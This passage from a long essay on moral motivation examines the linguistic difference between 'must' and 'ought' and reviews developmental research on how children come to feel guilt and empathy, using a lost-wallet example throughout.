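Another useful test would vary expected guilt while keeping the judgement the same. Researchers could take two groups who agree that keeping a lost wallet is wrong, and lead one group to expect less guilt if they keep it. If the expectation of pain moves people to return wallets, that group should return fewer. If people follow the norm for its own sake, or because they are rational in Smith's sense, the change should make little difference. A result in between would suggest that guilt adds to a motive people already have. The test would mostly concern anticipated guilt, though, and people might still feel an unexpected twinge at the moment of choice.

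Greenspan's claim is harder to test because it is about moral codes, not individuals. She could accept that Harman never feels guilt and that an experiment had lowered other people's guilt without changing their behaviour, and still say that no community could teach and sustain a morality without some painful emotion. To refute her, someone would need to find a community that had done this without any such emotion for several generations. Nobody seems to have found one, and nobody could create one as an experiment. Evidence about how children acquire moral feelings is probably the closest available, since it can at least show whether guilt comes before, after or along with good conduct.

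## 'Must' and 'ought' as ways of prohibiting

Ordinary speakers distinguish between "ought", "must" and "wrong", which philosophers often treat as near equivalents. The finder leaves herself some choice if she tells herself "I ought to take this wallet back to its owner", but not if she says "I mustn't keep it". Linguists say that "must" and "have to" express *strong necessity*, while "ought" and "should" express *weak necessity*. The difference matters for moral motivation because guilt and the feeling of being bound may be linked to only one of the two.

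### How the words differ

"I ought to return this wallet; in fact, I must" sounds natural. The reverse, "I must return it; in fact, I ought to", sounds odd because the speaker seems to be building up to something weaker than she has already said. Similarly, "I ought to, but I don't have to" makes sense, and "I have to, but it's not as if I ought to" doesn't. The linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou illustrated the contrast with "Employees must wash hands. Non-employees really ought to wash their hands, too."

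The same contrast appears outside morality. Ferreira (2023), in *A square of necessities*, considers advice to someone who needs to get to an airport. "You have to take a cab" means that a cab is the only way to get there, "you should take a cab" means that it is the best way, and "you can take a cab" means only that it is one way.

Saying "ought" instead of the stronger "must" can mislead people. In *Must I Do What I Ought?*, McNamara imagines sharing a drive to work with a colleague who plans to take the second of two exits. McNamara knows that a bridge on that route is closed, and at the first exit he says "You ought to turn here". This is true, but the colleague takes it for a mere preference and drives on, making them both late. "You must turn here" would have got them to work on time. Similarly, "you must" from a boss is usually an order, while "you ought to" is usually advice.

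McNamara argues that "ought" does not have a second, strong sense. "You ought to keep your promises" sounds like a demand, he says, only because keeping promises is something people must do anyway. Few people would hear "You ought to give more to charity" as an order, though it uses the same word. He thinks it is better not to give a word two meanings when one explains how people use it.

On this analysis, "must" is a way of prohibiting the alternatives. If the finder must give the wallet up, then she can't keep it, in the sense of "can't" that means "it isn't permissible to":

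- must *p* = not can (not *p*)

"Ought" doesn't rule out the alternatives in this way. The finder may think that she ought to return the wallet in person, but that she can leave it at the counter instead. Many philosophers have nevertheless defined a permissible act as any act except one that a person ought not to do. If McNamara is right, this definition wrongly treats advice against an act as a prohibition.

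### The best of the acceptable options

Von Fintel and Iatridou explain the difference with two standards, one of which rules options out while the other ranks what is left. Their account goes roughly like this:

1. Start with all the ways things could go, given the facts. Linguists call these "possible worlds".
2. Apply a primary standard, such as the law or the basic rules of morality. The worlds that do best by this standard are the acceptable ones.
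3. Apply a secondary standard, made up of less binding considerations, to pick out the best of the acceptable worlds.

Let *A* be the set of acceptable worlds and *B* the set of the best worlds in *A*. Then:

- "must *p*" is true if *p* holds in every world in *A*.
- "ought *p*" is true if *p* holds in every world in *B*.
- "can *p*" is true if *p* holds in at least one world in *A*.

Every world in *B* is also in *A*, so anything the finder must do is something she ought to do. The reverse doesn't follow, because *p* might hold in all the best worlds but fail in some that are merely acceptable. This explains why people can strengthen "ought" to "must" but can't weaken "must" to "ought".

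Suppose the owner's driving licence gives an address ten minutes' walk away. The finder can keep the wallet, hand it in at the counter or take it to the owner. A rule against keeping other people's property excludes the first option, and nothing excludes the other two. Taking the wallet to the owner is better than handing it in, because he will have his money tonight and nobody at the café can lose the wallet.

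| Course of action | In every acceptable world? | In every best world? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not keeping the wallet | Yes | Yes | She must not keep it |
| Returning it in person | No | Yes | She ought to, but doesn't have to |
| Handing it in at the counter | No | No | She can, but it isn't what she ought to do |

The verdicts depend on what else she could do. If the staff refused to take lost property and she had no other way of getting the wallet to its owner, she would have to return it in person. Returning it would be no more valuable than before, but she would have no acceptable alternative.

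The philosopher Alex Silk objects that von Fintel and Iatridou don't explain in general what makes one standard primary and another secondary, beyond describing secondary standards as less coercive or less certain. So their account describes the structure of "must" and "ought" without explaining why a rule about property should exclude an option when the owner's convenience only ranks it lower.

### The least one can do

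McNamara had already proposed a very similar structure, and he pointed out that a ranking of acceptable options has a bottom as well as a top. People call the bottom "the least you can do". In the wallet case, that is handing the wallet in at the counter. On his account, an act goes *beyond the call of duty* if it is permissible but a person who did only the minimum would not do it. Returning the wallet in person therefore goes beyond the call of duty, even though it is what the finder ought to do.

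That sounds paradoxical only if "ought" means "has a duty to". Philosophers who assume this meaning have trouble accounting for acts that are better than duty requires. McNamara thinks this also explains why utilitarianism seems both attractive and too demanding. It is plausible that people ought to do the best they can, but much less plausible that they must.

Some acceptable options are neither the best nor the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts* gives the example of someone who is obliged to contact another person on business and can do so by emailing, calling or visiting. If emailing is the minimum and visiting is best, someone who calls does more than the minimum but less than they ought to.

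The ranking also has to take account of the cost to the finder. She could please the owner even more by adding twenty pounds of her own. If the ranking measures only how well things go for the owner, she ought to add the twenty pounds, or forty if she can afford it. Hardly anyone would advise that. People who agree about what "ought" means can still disagree about how much the cost to the finder should count.

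### Rules, scales and open questions

Björnsson and Shanklin (2011), in *'Must', 'Ought' and the Structure of Standards*, doubt that the number of standards explains the difference between "must" and "ought". Suppose some colleagues are scheduling a seminar. The speaker can't come on Monday, and the colleagues have promised to keep Tuesday free, so they conclude "We have to hold it on Wednesday". "Have to" sounds right even though they used two separate considerations to narrow the options. And people who hear about a natural disaster may say "We ought to contribute" without first using another standard to decide which options are acceptable.

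Björnsson and Shanklin instead distinguish two kinds of standard. A *requirement* is a condition that an option either meets or fails, and a *scale* ranks options as better or worse. "Must" means that a requirement selects the option, and "ought" means that a scale does. The verdicts about the wallet stay the same, because keeping it fails a requirement and returning it in person ranks highest on a scale of helpfulness. "Must" still seems stronger than "ought", because anyone who treats something as a requirement will rank the options that meet it above those that don't.

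This proposal has trouble with people who think that morality requires the best option. Such a person uses a scale to find the best option and then treats being the best as a requirement, so the proposal implies that she would say the finder *must* return the wallet in person. Björnsson and Shanklin accept this. But anyone who chooses the best option rejects the others for not being the best, and people don't usually say "must" when they do this. Björnsson and Shanklin reply that "must" goes with whichever requirement is most salient in the context. This is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to test, because a theorist can often decide afterwards which requirement was salient.

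Silk thinks "must" and "ought" commit a speaker to different things. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to fight in the Resistance or look after his sick mother. If he and a friend have agreed only that family is very important, the friend will naturally say "You ought to look after your mother". If they have agreed that family is more important than country, "You must" becomes natural. On Silk's view, "must" commits the friend to saying that looking after the man's mother is necessary as things actually stand, while "ought" lets the two of them plan as if it were necessary but leaves open whether something else outweighs it.

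Von Fintel and Iatridou think an "ought" leaves open other acceptable options, while Silk thinks it leaves open whether the act is necessary at all. The wallet case favours von Fintel and Iatridou. The finder knows all the relevant facts and has no doubts about how to weigh them, but she can still naturally say that she ought to return the wallet in person but doesn't have to. Björnsson and Shanklin make the same objection with two roads to work, one slightly prettier and less bumpy. Even when the travellers agree about everything, they ought to take the nicer road but don't have to.

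Other examples favour Silk. A husband might say that he must tell his wife about an affair, though he knows he shouldn't because it will only hurt her. If "must" always implied "ought", he would be contradicting himself. Silk is tentative about this example, and his opponents can say that the husband has switched standards, from honesty when he says "must" to kindness when he says "shouldn't".

Silk also appeals to other languages. Spanish, Greek and Hungarian speakers can express "ought" by adding the marking they use for hypothetical situations to their word for "must", which makes "ought" look like a less committed "must". The English word "ought" was itself once a past form of "owe". But Ferreira shows that Portuguese has a separate verb for weak necessity, and that adding the hypothetical marking to its word for "must" doesn't turn it into "ought". The pattern is common enough to be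 suggestive, but it can't settle what the English words mean.

### What stands behind a 'must'

The philosopher Michael Ridge comes close to saying that a threat of punishment stands behind every "must". He thinks "must" relates to standards that require things, and that people who require something are disposed to insist on it and to impose sanctions on anyone who doesn't comply. Björnsson and Shanklin object that someone who says "You simply must see the Rembrandt exhibition" isn't going to punish anybody who misses it. They think sanctions go naturally with "must" because a sanction needs a definite breach to respond to. It is much easier to tell whether the finder kept the wallet than whether she could have been more helpful.

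The same may be true of Mill's internal sanction, the pain of conscience. Someone who kept the wallet she found would know exactly what to feel guilty about, but someone who had been a bit less kind than she could have been might find it hard to say where she went wrong.

Greenspan's 2007 paper "Practical Reasons and Moral 'Ought'" suggests a different explanation. She distinguishes reasons that favour an act from reasons that criticise the alternative. The owner's pleasure at getting his wallet back the same evening favours returning it in person, but it isn't necessarily a criticism of the finder if she leaves it at the counter. But his claim to his money is a criticism of her if she keeps it, and she would need to answer it. Even many favouring reasons together need not create a requirement, because a person can acknowledge that an option is attractive and still decline it. A requirement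 arises when a serious criticism of the alternatives goes unanswered.

This fits Greenspan's account of goads, because passing up something good need not bother anyone much, but an unanswered criticism is uncomfortable to think about. It also fits her idea that moral teaching starts with "Don't!" But the distinction doesn't show which criticisms are serious. Someone might criticise the finder for leaving the owner to collect his own wallet, and she would need a reason to think this criticism has less force.

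Bernard Williams thought that some "musts" come from the character of the person who says them. He called it *practical necessity* when a person deliberates about what to do and concludes "I must" or "I can't". Roman Altshuler explains the idea in a chapter of Perry and Herrera (2013), *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams*. Suppose the finder thinks about the eighty pounds and her unpaid electricity bill, and concludes that she simply can't keep the wallet. On Williams's view, she has made a decision and also learned something about herself. In deliberating, she applied her existing dispositions, such as her honesty, to this wallet, and she may not have known in advance that they would rule out keeping it.

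Williams distinguished this *moral incapacity* from a psychological one. A painfully shy finder may be unable to knock on a stranger's door even if she tries, and she treats her shyness as a fact to plan around. The finder who can't keep the money won't try to keep it. Her incapacity is the conclusion of her thinking rather than one of the facts she starts from. It covers only intentional acts, so she might still walk off with the wallet in her bag by mistake. She can't give it up when it becomes inconvenient, because, as Williams put it, "nothing one can lose at will is an incapacity".

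Craig Taylor (1995), in *Moral Incapacity*, replied with the case of a revolutionary who deliberates, decides to kill a man who has betrayed his group, and finds that he can't pull the trigger. All his deliberation supported shooting, so his incapacity doesn't seem to be a conclusion he reached. Williams's account doesn't require actual deliberation, provided that the revolutionary *could* have reached "I can't" by deliberating from dispositions he already had. This saves the account, but it makes it hard to tell a moral incapacity from squeamishness, because an observer has to decide which of the revolutionary's dispositions could have given him a reason.

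Huckleberry Finn is a similar case. He believes he ought to report Jim, but he can't bring himself to. If his inability is a moral incapacity in Williams's sense, his "can't" expresses his character better than his "ought" does. So practical necessity is not the same as moral obligation. Williams used "moral" very broadly, and a person whose deepest loyalty was to a criminal gang could find that he must do something terrible.

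Williams's "must", unlike the "must" on a notice, has motivational force more or less by definition, because it describes what a person's own character will let her do. An amoralist can agree that people mustn't keep lost wallets, in the sense that the rules forbid it, and then keep one. Internalists might point to Silk's observation that "You ought to help your mother, but you won't" sounds fine, while "You must help your mother, but you won't" sounds strange. Silk quotes the philosopher Eric Campbell, who says that what one must not do is "off the table". But the "must" sentence is about whether somebody else will act, so its strangeness can't come from the speaker's own motivation. Silk's explanation is that people who use "must" talk as if the other person will comply. If that is right, the strangeness comes from how people converse and gives internalism little support.

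### Guilt for a 'must' and regret for an 'ought'

One proposal is that if "must" marks a demand and "ought" only a recommendation, breaching a "must" warrants guilt, while falling short of an "ought" warrants at most regret. Someone who finds a wallet and keeps it should feel guilty. If she hands it in at a counter and later hears that the owner spent an anxious night, she might wish she had taken it straight to the owner, but she would have nothing to feel guilty about.

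The proposal fits well with Gibbard's analysis of "wrong" in terms of guilt and resentment. It also fits the contrast in Darwall's *What Are Moral Reasons?* (2017) between obligation, which involves accountability, and mere recommendation. But the proposal is too simple as it stands, and there are exceptions for both "must" and "ought".

Many "musts" have nothing to do with guilt. If a traveller has to take a cab to the airport and doesn't, she misses her flight and has reason to feel only regret. The proposal therefore has to be about moral "musts", and only genuine ones, because Huck's society told him that he must report runaway slaves, and he did nothing wrong by staying silent.

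Moral dilemmas are a harder problem for the proposal. The woman who promised her dying friend never to reveal his secret now has to lie to his daughter or break her word. In McNamara's system, a person can't be subject to two overriding "musts" that conflict, because whatever she must do has to be permissible. He also offers a weaker system that lets "oughts" conflict, but not "musts". So the woman is at most caught between two "oughts", and the proposal implies that she should feel no more than regret, whereas Greenspan thinks guilt would be appropriate. Defenders of the proposal could say that each rule has its own "must", so that if she lies, she does what she must not do *as far as lying is concerned*. That would allow guilt, but it would also allow guilt about breaking a rule when that was the right thing to do.

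Some "oughts" also seem to support more than regret. *Priority modality* (Kaufmann, 2026) describes the philosopher Mark Schroeder's distinction between two uses of the word. "Larry ought to win the lottery" says that it would be good if he won. "Larry ought to buy a ticket", on its most natural reading, is advice about what to do, and Schroeder thinks this use makes Larry accountable for doing it. If he is right, accountability isn't limited to "must", though a person can be accountable for a choice without deserving to feel guilty about it.

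Nye offers a way to soften the proposal. He thinks feelings of obligation can be fitting responses to what morality recommends as well as to what it requires, but that an act is required only if the reasons for feeling obligated are conclusive. On this view, the finder might have some reason to feel obligated to return the wallet in person, but not enough to make it a duty. Someone who ought to visit a lonely uncle more often may likewise have some reason to feel slightly guilty, though he has done nothing that others could fairly blame him for.

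A man who never visits his uncle, never gives to charity and never does anybody a favour may not have breached a "must" on any particular day. But people plausibly must help others *sometimes*, and by now he has broken that rule. If he feels guilty about not visiting today, the guilt may be about ten years of not helping anyone. The proposal therefore works well for single acts that clearly breach a "must", but poorly for duties that people can fulfil in many ways and at many times.

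### Moral don'ts and moral dos

Psychologists have studied something close to this proposal, though they look at what people do feel rather than what they should feel. Sheikh and Janoff-Bulman (2010), in *Tracing the Self-Regulatory Bases of Moral Emotions*, distinguish *proscriptive* morality, which is about what not to do, from *prescriptive* morality, which is about what to do. They think the first depends on an avoidance system, which holds people back from bad outcomes, and the second on an approach system, which moves them towards good ones.

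In experiments they ran with Hepp, they primed participants with approach or avoidance, varied the wording of moral statements, and used questionnaires measuring sensitivity to reward and punishment. Avoidance was linked to proscriptive morality (the don'ts) and approach to prescriptive morality (the dos). Participants regarded the don'ts as more mandatory and the dos as more discretionary. They blamed others more for doing what they shouldn't than for failing to do what they should, and gave more credit for good deeds than for restraint.

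Whether a judgement tells people to do something or not to do it is separate from whether it uses "must" or "ought". "Parents *must* feed their children" is a strong requirement to act, while "guests *ought not* to stay too long" is a weak recommendation against acting. Sheikh and Janoff-Bulman describe both of their systems with the weak word, as "I should" and "I should not". If people hear "should not" as stricter than "should", the extra strictness comes from the kind of act, not the verb. Prohibitions may seem stricter because they are usually easier to comply with completely. The finder, for example, can go all day without stealing but can't spend all day helping people.

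Small children also seem to treat dos and don'ts differently. Sheikh and Janoff-Bulman review studies in which Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues observed the same children at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. The children complied more with don'ts, such as leaving an attractive toy alone, than with dos, such as tidying up toys. Children who were good at one kind of don't at one age tended to be good at don'ts later, but this didn't predict how well they would do with dos. More fearful children were better at holding back from forbidden things but no better at tidying up.

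These results suggest that fear helps enforce prohibitions in early childhood but does little to get children to do good things. They don't show that the children thought touching the toy was wrong, since a toddler may leave it alone only because she is afraid of what her mother will do.

The surprising part of the theory concerns guilt and shame. If prohibitions are the strictest part of morality, one might expect people to feel guilty when they break them. Sheikh and Janoff-Bulman instead link broken prohibitions with shame, and failures to do good with guilt. People who focus on a prohibition see themselves as the thief or liar they ought not to be, while people who focus on a positive duty think about the good act they left undone and can still try to make up for it. The evidence comes from several designs:

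- Questionnaire scores for avoidance and approach predicted proneness to shame and guilt differently.
- Priming people with things they should not do produced more shame than priming them with things they should do, and priming them with things they should do produced more guilt.
- Stories about breaking prohibitions, including stories about gambling and overeating, produced more shame than guilt.

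The review reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much of people's shame and guilt the distinction explains. Another weakness is that the stories describe gambling and overeating, which mostly harm the person who does them and which people already think of as failures of self-control. These acts could produce shame because there is no victim to apologise to, rather than because someone has broken a prohibition. A story about hitting a friend would be a fairer test, since it involves both a clear prohibition and someone to make amends to.

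Sheikh and Janoff-Bulman accept that people can often see the same act either way. A man who has an affair can think of himself as a cheat and feel ashamed, or think of how he failed his partner and feel guilty. Someone who kept the wallet could dwell on being a thief or on the owner she could have helped. If so, whether people feel guilt or shame depends partly on what they attend to, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether they have broken a "must" or fallen short of an "ought".

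Sheikh and Janoff-Bulman trace the two systems back to upbringing. Restrictive parents rely on threats, punishment and control, which make children anxious, attentive to prohibitions and prone to shame. Warm parents encourage empathy and a focus on doing good, and their children are more prone to guilt. As evidence, they cite Diana Baumrind's research on parenting styles. Adolescents with strict and cold parents were the least likely to use drugs or get into similar trouble, but they were more anxious and less helpful than those whose parents were both strict and warm. Adolescents with warm parents who set few limits were helpful, but more likely to use drugs.

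The pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the parents caused it. As Sheikh and Janoff-Bulman point out, a child's temperament can also influence how the parents behave, and a fearful child may be anxious however warm the parents are. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't imply that parents should avoid prohibitions. The adolescents who did well on both counts had parents who set firm limits and were also affectionate.

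### Does the wording change what people do?

There is little direct evidence on whether "must" moves people more than "ought". The studies of proscriptive and prescriptive morality compare different kinds of duty, and Kochanska's studies compare different tasks. To isolate the effect of the words, researchers would have to ask people to do the same thing for the same reason, changing only the verb, and measure what they did. They would also need to check that the stronger word hadn't convinced people the request was more important.

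The closest experiments suggest that stronger language can backfire. In "American Graffiti" (1976), James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put up signs in university toilets. Some read "Do not write on these walls under any circumstances", and others politely asked people not to write on the walls. The stern signs attracted more graffiti. The usual explanation is *reactance*, an urge to reassert a freedom that someone is trying to take away. But the experiment did not compare "must" with "ought", because both signs were prohibitions and they differed in politeness as well as force. The result also may not apply to moral judgements, since few people have strong moral views about writing on toilet walls.

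In "'I Don't' versus 'I Can't'", Vanessa Patrick and Henrik Hagtvedt (2012) asked students who wanted to eat healthily to practise refusing temptation by telling themselves "I don't" or "I can't". As the students left, they could choose a chocolate bar or a granola bar. In the "I don't" group, 64% chose the granola bar, compared with 39% in the "I can't" group. Patrick and Hagtvedt's explanation is that "I can't" suggests a restriction from outside, whereas "I don't" expresses a policy of one's own.

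That result is about snacks, but it bears on Williams's idea that "I can't" may express a person's own character. The finder who says "I can't keep this" could mean that the rules forbid it, or that she isn't someone who could do it. If Patrick and Hagtvedt are right, she may find the eighty pounds harder to resist when she means the first than when she means the second, even though the words are the same.

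## How children come to feel guilt and empathy

Mill and Greenspan both think that people acquire moral feelings, such as unease about keeping a stranger's wallet, in childhood and largely from other people. Developmental psychologists have proposed several ways in which a child could come to feel bad at the thought of doing wrong.

Suppose three-year-old Maya hits her little brother Leo for taking her toy train. Leo cries, and their father comes over. In a few years, Maya will probably feel uneasy just thinking about hitting Leo, even when no adult is around.

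### Four ways to learn not to hit

The oldest explanation is *avoidance learning*, which psychologists first studied in animals. It works roughly like this:

1. Maya hits Leo, and her father shouts at her or takes the train away.
2. After a few such episodes she gets anxious as soon as she raises her hand, because raising it has usually come just before trouble.
3. When she lowers her hand, the anxiety fades. The relief rewards her for stopping, so she stops sooner next time.
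4. Eventually she feels anxious when she only thinks about hitting him.

Once Maya stops herself, she rarely finds out whether her father would still punish her, which may help the anxiety last. Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber tested part of this account with schoolboys in 1965. They reprimanded some boys as the boys reached for an attractive toy, and others only after they had picked it up. When the researchers later left each boy alone with another attractive toy, the boys they had reprimanded while reaching were less likely to touch it. This fits the idea that anxiety attaches to whatever comes just before the punishment.

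Some animals break off an attack when their opponent shows submission. Drawing on research into this behaviour, James Blair proposed in 1995 that humans also have a *violence inhibition mechanism*. On his account, Leo's crying makes Maya stop and feel unpleasant arousal. After this has happened several times, she associates hitting with Leo's distress, even if nobody punishes her and her father plays no part. Just imagining the blow then brings back the feeling.

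A nurse who makes a child cry by giving him an injection doesn't feel guilty, so when Maya hits Leo and he cries, something must teach her that his crying is her fault. Martin Hoffman thought that parents teach this through *induction*, which means disciplining a child by pointing out how the act affected the person harmed. Maya's father says, "Look at Leo. He's crying because you hit him." Looking at Leo upsets Maya, and Hoffman called this *empathic distress*. When she also understands that she caused Leo's tears, some of her distress about him becomes distress about what she did, which is guilt.

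Hoffman thought that children remember these episodes as a kind of script, in which an impulse leads to a blow, the blow to tears, and the tears to guilt. Later, the impulse alone can bring the rest to mind. Maya is also likely to remember what her father said about Leo better than who said it, so the guilt will seem to come from her. Hoffman believed that the father has to apply some pressure, or Maya will ignore him. But if he frightens her, she will think about herself and not about Leo.

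Greenspan stresses how children pick up feelings from adults' expressions, which requires less language. Adults, Greenspan points out, exaggerate their feelings for children's benefit, and they encourage children to show some feelings and discourage others, such as sadness over their own scrapes or anger at playmates. So when Maya looks up and sees her father's horrified face, she feels some of the horror herself and attaches it to what she has just done.

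There is good evidence that adults' facial expressions can stop a child. In 1985 James Sorce and his colleagues put one-year-olds on a glass-topped table with an apparent drop under the far half, and had their mothers stand at the other end. Fourteen of 19 babies crossed when their mother looked happy, 2 of 18 when she looked angry, and none of 17 when she looked frightened. The babies couldn't have understood any rule about the table. But the experiment doesn't show that they would have stayed back on another day with no face to look at. Greenspan also allows that early lessons of this kind may not separate moral rules from prudential ones. For example, Maya's father probably looks just as horrified when she reaches for a hot stove.

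All four processes could occur within the same minute, and a child may need several of them, but they explain different kinds of guilt. Induction and Blair's mechanism both require a victim, so they don't easily explain why someone feels guilty about flipping a light switch on the Sabbath. Avoidance learning and adults' expressions can attach discomfort to any act, which fits Mill's view that early training can make people feel bound to do almost anything. They would also explain Huckleberry Finn's guilt about helping Jim. But avoidance learning doesn't explain why Maya wants to comfort Leo, since a child who had learned only from punishment would have no reason to go near him.

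### Why babies cry when other babies cry

Blair and Hoffman both assume that other people's distress upsets children without special training. The classic evidence is contagious crying. In one early experiment, three-day-old babies cried more in response to another newborn's cry than to white noise, an artificial cry or an older infant's cry. Other researchers found that newborns start crying sooner when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear a recording of their own cry. Hoffman, who ran one of these experiments with Abraham Sagi, interpreted the reaction as an early form of empathy.

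Ted Ruffman and other critics suggested that the babies might simply dislike the noise or be reacting to something new. Silence and white noise are poor comparisons because neither has the harsh, uneven sound of a cry. For a closer comparison, Ruffman and his colleagues showed two-year-olds a video of a baby crying and another of a calm baby accompanied by white noise matched to the acoustic properties of crying, in *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* (2019). The toddlers had much the same slightly negative reaction to both, but looked happier when they saw a baby laughing.

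The largest recent study supports Hoffman. *Contagious Crying Revisited* (Vreden, Renner and colleagues, 2025) tested 313 infants aged ten to eleven months, 256 in Uganda and 57 in Britain. Each infant sat on their mother's lap and heard a minute each of crying, laughing, babbling, and an artificial siren whose loudness rose and fell like a baby's cry. The mothers' ears were covered so they couldn't pass on their own reactions. A thermal camera recorded the temperature of the infants' noses, which changes with emotional arousal. It changed more during the crying than during the siren or the babbling, and the infants also showed stronger behavioural reactions to the crying than to the siren or the laughter.

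This makes it unlikely that the infants only disliked the noise. The thermal results show only that voices aroused the infants, because Vreden and colleagues counted temperature changes in either direction, and laughter also produced larger changes than the siren. The evidence that the infants shared the *distress* therefore comes mainly from their behaviour. By ten months, infants have also had time to learn a good deal about what crying means.

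Even if infants catch each other's distress, they may not know whose it is, let alone care about it. *The typical and atypical development of empathy*, which includes observations of toddlers in everyday settings, describes children under three as mostly indifferent when a classmate cried. This is consistent with Hoffman's view that concern for another person develops gradually out of contagion. But it suggests that an adult who says "Look at Leo", as Maya's father does, may be drawing the child's attention to distress she would otherwise have ignored.

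### Breaking the experimenter's favourite toy

It is hard to study guilt in small children because it has no distinctive facial expression and they can't describe it well. Researchers also can't ask a toddler to do something terrible. Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues solved this problem by arranging accidents. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children’s Conscience and Self-Regulation*, describe the procedure:

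1. An experimenter whom the child knows shows the child a toy, explains how special it is to her, and asks the child to be careful.
2. The child starts to handle the toy, and it falls apart, because the researchers have rigged it.
3. The experimenter expresses mild regret and sits quietly for a minute.
4. She asks what happened, then leaves for 30 seconds to "fix" the toy.
5. She comes back with an undamaged copy and reassures the child.

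Researchers then go through the video a few seconds at a time, looking for signs such as squirming, a lowered gaze, confession and apology. Most children react. In *The Autonomic Signature of Guilt in Children*, a study of 14 children, 21% avoided the experimenter's gaze before the mishap and 71% afterwards. Twelve of the 14 tried to repair the toy.

In *Guilt in young children* (2002), Kochanska and three colleagues put 106 children through two such mishaps at each of three ages: 22, 33 and 45 months. Children who showed a lot of guilt at one age tended to show it at the next, and girls showed more than boys at 33 and 45 months. At 56 months, the children who had shown more guilt were less likely to break rules. The results are consistent with a fearful temperament making children prone to guilt, and guilt then holding them back from breaking rules. But the researchers didn't change how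 fearful or guilty anyone was, so the results could have other explanations.

Children's scores on measures of conscience can also change a lot as they grow. A child who is unbothered by a broken toy at two may be quite upset by one at four. Kochanska and Aksan report that correlations between a child's scores at one age and the next usually fall between the 0.30s and the 0.60s. Squaring these correlations shows that scores at one age predict between about a tenth and a half of the differences between children at the next.

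Self-control also kept some children out of trouble. Kochanska, Barry and colleagues (2009), in *Guilt and Effortful Control*, followed groups of 57 and 99 children and also measured *effortful control*, the ability to hold back from something one wants to do. Children with better effortful control were later less disruptive if they felt little guilt, but it made no difference among children who felt a lot. Kochanska and colleagues suggest that guilt restrains children automatically, through unpleasant memories of past wrongdoing, whereas self-control takes deliberate effort.

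This gives Harman some support. Some children who felt little guilt behaved well enough, apparently because they could restrain themselves. But parents and teachers rated how disruptive the children were, and a child who isn't disruptive may still be unkind. The children with little guilt also still felt some, though they showed less of it than other children did.

The mishaps may not measure guilt. A child who squirms when a toy breaks may be ashamed, or afraid that the experimenter will be cross. Kochanska and Aksan think it is premature to separate guilt from shame in children this young, who tend to show a mixture of unpleasant feelings. In *Developmental trajectory from early responses to transgressions to future antisocial behavior*, Kim, Kochanska and colleagues call the reaction "tense discomfort" rather than guilt.

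### Putting things right at three

In *The prosocial functions of early social emotions* (2018), Amrisha Vaish tries to distinguish guilt from related feelings by treating it as a combination of sympathy for a victim and awareness of having caused the harm. Either could lead a child to help without the other. Maya might fetch Leo a plaster because she feels sorry for him, without realising that she hurt him. Or she might knock over his tower and then rebuild it because she likes towers, without caring that it was his.

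Vaish and her colleagues compared children who had caused harm, children who had seen someone else cause it, and children in situations where the same thing happened but nobody minded. Three-year-olds tried hardest to put things right when they had caused the harm themselves. Two-year-olds' efforts did not differ between the situations. So by age three, children seem to have a motive to make amends that neither sympathy nor a wish to tidy up fully explains.

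In another experiment, Vaish and her colleagues measured the size of children's pupils, which widen when people are aroused. When children had only watched an accident, their arousal fell no matter who repaired the damage. But when three-year-olds had caused the accident, their arousal fell if they were able to repair the damage themselves and stayed high if someone else did. The pattern was weaker in two-year-olds. This finding bears on the complaint that guilty people only want relief from their discomfort. Making amends did relieve these children, but seeing someone else fix the problem didn't, so their discomfort seems to have been about their own part in the harm or their relationship with the person they had harmed.

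Children take longer to recognise guilt in other people than to feel it. Vaish reports that five-year-olds preferred a wrongdoer who showed remorse ("It's my fault") to one who didn't, and gave her more. Four-year-olds did this only if she also said sorry, perhaps because adults so often tell children to say it. This gap bears on Nichols's objection to Gibbard, that children judge hitting to be wrong years before they understand guilt. Gibbard's analysis requires children who make this judgement to think that guilt would make sense. Three-year-olds may well *feel* guilty about hitting, but a child who can't yet recognise guilt in others probably doesn't think this.

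### Explaining, shouting and temperament

If Hoffman is right, children whose parents explain to them how they have harmed others should develop more guilt and empathy than children whose parents rely on *power assertion*, which means threats, force and taking away privileges. The correlations mostly fit this prediction. In a 1996 study of 78 children aged 11 to 14, Julia Krevans and John Gibbs found that those whose parents used more induction and less power assertion were more empathic, and that the more empathic children were more helpful. In a 2002 review, Elizabeth Gershoff combined 15 studies of corporal punishment and found that children whose parents hit them more had internalised moral rules less well, by about a third of a standard deviation. In Kochanska's sample of 106 children, those whose mothers used more power assertion showed less guilt when the toy broke.

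The last result is hard to explain if guilt is only a fear of punishment, because the children with the harshest discipline should then have been the most upset. Kochanska and Aksan suggest that power assertion makes children resentful, so they blame their parents instead of themselves. But a supporter of avoidance learning could answer that these children had learned to fear their mothers and had no reason to fear a pleasant experimenter with a broken boat.

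None of these correlations shows that the discipline caused the difference. Parents may start shouting because explaining has failed with a child who doesn't mind hurting her brother. Kim and colleagues found signs of this in 102 families, which they followed until the children were eight. When parent and child had an insecure relationship, toddlers who were less troubled by the mishaps faced stronger pressure from their parents at age four and later had more behaviour problems. In secure relationships, low discomfort did not predict later problems. The researchers found a similar contrast between more and less responsive mothers in a study of 186 low-income mothers and toddlers. Parents and children also share genes, and an irritable mother may have an irritable child for that reason alone.

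Kochanska and Aksan describe several attempts to separate the child's contribution from the parent's. Fearful toddlers felt more guilt later, and children of power-assertive mothers felt less. Each link remained after the researchers controlled for the other factor and for the child's earlier guilt. Power assertion was also still linked to worse conduct after they controlled for the child's defiance. These checks make it less likely that temperament explains everything, but they can't rule out the effect of something the researchers didn't measure.

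How well this discipline works also seems to depend on the child's temperament. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience mainly in fearful children. Fearless children had a stronger conscience when their relationship with their mother was secure and responsive, however she disciplined them. Kochanska suggests that a mild telling-off makes a fearful child just anxious enough to take notice, whereas a fearless child barely registers it, and harsher discipline would mostly make the fearless child angry. Fearless children may instead adopt their parents' rules because they enjoy cooperating with them. If so, some children learn to behave well through something closer to affection than to discomfort, which Greenspan's theory allows but doesn't emphasise.

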